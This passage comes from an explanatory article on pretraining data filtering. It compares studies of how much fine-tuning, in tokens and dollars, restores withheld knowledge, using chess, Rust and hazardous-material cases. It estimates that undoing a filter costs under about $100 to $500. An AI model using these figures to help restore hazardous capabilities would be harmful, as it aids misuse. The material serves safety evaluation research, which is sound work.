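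| Study | Compared with removal after training | Cost of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters | More than 10 times as resistant | 305 million tokens, 0.055% of pretraining |
| Shilov and colleagues, 254 million parameters | About 7 times as many tokens | 85–92 million tokens |
| Rathi and Radford, 1.8 billion parameters | 1.5 to 13 times as many tokens | Under 0.2% of pretraining |
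| Marosi and Antal, chess models | 5 to 20 times as many tokens | 0.10–0.78% of the tokens needed from scratch |
| Maiwald and colleagues, 3 billion parameters | Not tested | $47–79 |

The figures in the last column aren't directly comparable, because the researchers withheld different subjects and defined recovery differently. Most counted a capability as recovered once the model predicted text on the subject as well as a model trained on unfiltered data, which may happen long before it can answer hard questions.

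Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. But that is the price of the longest attack O'Brien and colleagues ran, at 10,000 steps, which they say their models resisted. Full recovery may therefore cost more, but it would probably still be affordable, since an attack ten times as long would cost around $500. O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not very much, because anyone able to run 100 steps could run several thousand more at little extra cost.

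They think good data may be the real bottleneck. The WMDP questions and accompanying texts cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect. Data for protein models is much easier to get because most of the relevant sequences are public. A filter can therefore give useful protection when the withheld material is rare, but very little when anyone can download it.

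### What the rest of the data teaches

Marosi and Antal's chess models also help explain why a filtered model learns the missing skill so quickly. Some were trained only on games without checks. When first given positions with the king in check, they often chose illegal moves that left it there. But among legal moves, their top-ranked move matched the one actually played in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for normally trained models. They had already learned how the pieces move and which moves are good, and lacked little more than the rule about saving the king.

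The researchers then tested whether this general knowledge was why later learning took so little training. They invented a false rule for replying to check that was as hard for a new model to learn as the true one. Experienced models that had never learned to reply to check needed 2.4 to 16 times as much training to learn the false rule as the true one. So what they had learned from the rest of the game helped with the true rule in particular, rather than just making them faster learners in general.

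For this skill, a simple formula describes what happens when a filter lets some material through. If f is the share of examples that remain, the model's odds of choosing a legal reply are

odds(f) = f · odds(1) + (1 − f) · odds(0),

where odds(1) belongs to a model with all the examples and odds(0) to one with none, at the same stage of general progress. Suppose those odds are 20 to 1 and 2 to 1. A filter that misses a tenth of the examples gives 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 2, or 3.8 to 1. The model then succeeds 79% of the time, compared with 95% without filtering and 67% with a perfect filter. Even the perfect filter can't lower performance below what the other data supports. The formula also predicted how well a model with seven billion parameters knew capital cities, but it was less accurate for most other skills the researchers tried.

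As the chess models improved, the odds on the withheld skill for those trained without the examples fell from about 13% of the normal model's odds to about 1.4%. This is why filtering looks more effective in larger models, which usually make more general progress. But as the chess models improved, they also needed less data to learn the withheld skill.

Marosi and Antal found something similar in a seven-billion-parameter language model after removing 97% of the documents about the programming language Rust from its training data. The model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model at the same stage. After they restored the documents, it closed half of this gap with 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. Its ability to write working programs took longer to recover. After further training equal to 13% of the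 tokens in its whole training run, which was much longer than any attack in *Deep Ignorance*, the share of its programs that compiled rose from 18% to 37%, compared with 41% for the unfiltered model.

The evidence on model size is mixed. In the ESM-2 study, larger models needed more tokens to recover, both in total and as a share of pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues trained all their models on the same number of tokens, whereas Rathi and Radford gave larger models more, which may explain why the share fell in one study and rose in the other. Rathi and Radford also warn that the benefit of filtering could reverse in much larger models if they can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses or a user puts in a prompt.

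A low score on the withheld subject is therefore a poor guide to how hard it would be to teach the model that subject later. Among Marosi and Antal's models that scored near the bottom, the score predicted which of two would be easier to teach only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Comparing each model's general progress with how well a normally trained model does at that stage was right 85% of the time. Developers can also measure the difficulty directly by fine-tuning a filtered model on the withheld data before releasing the model, as OpenAI did with hazardous material for gpt-oss.
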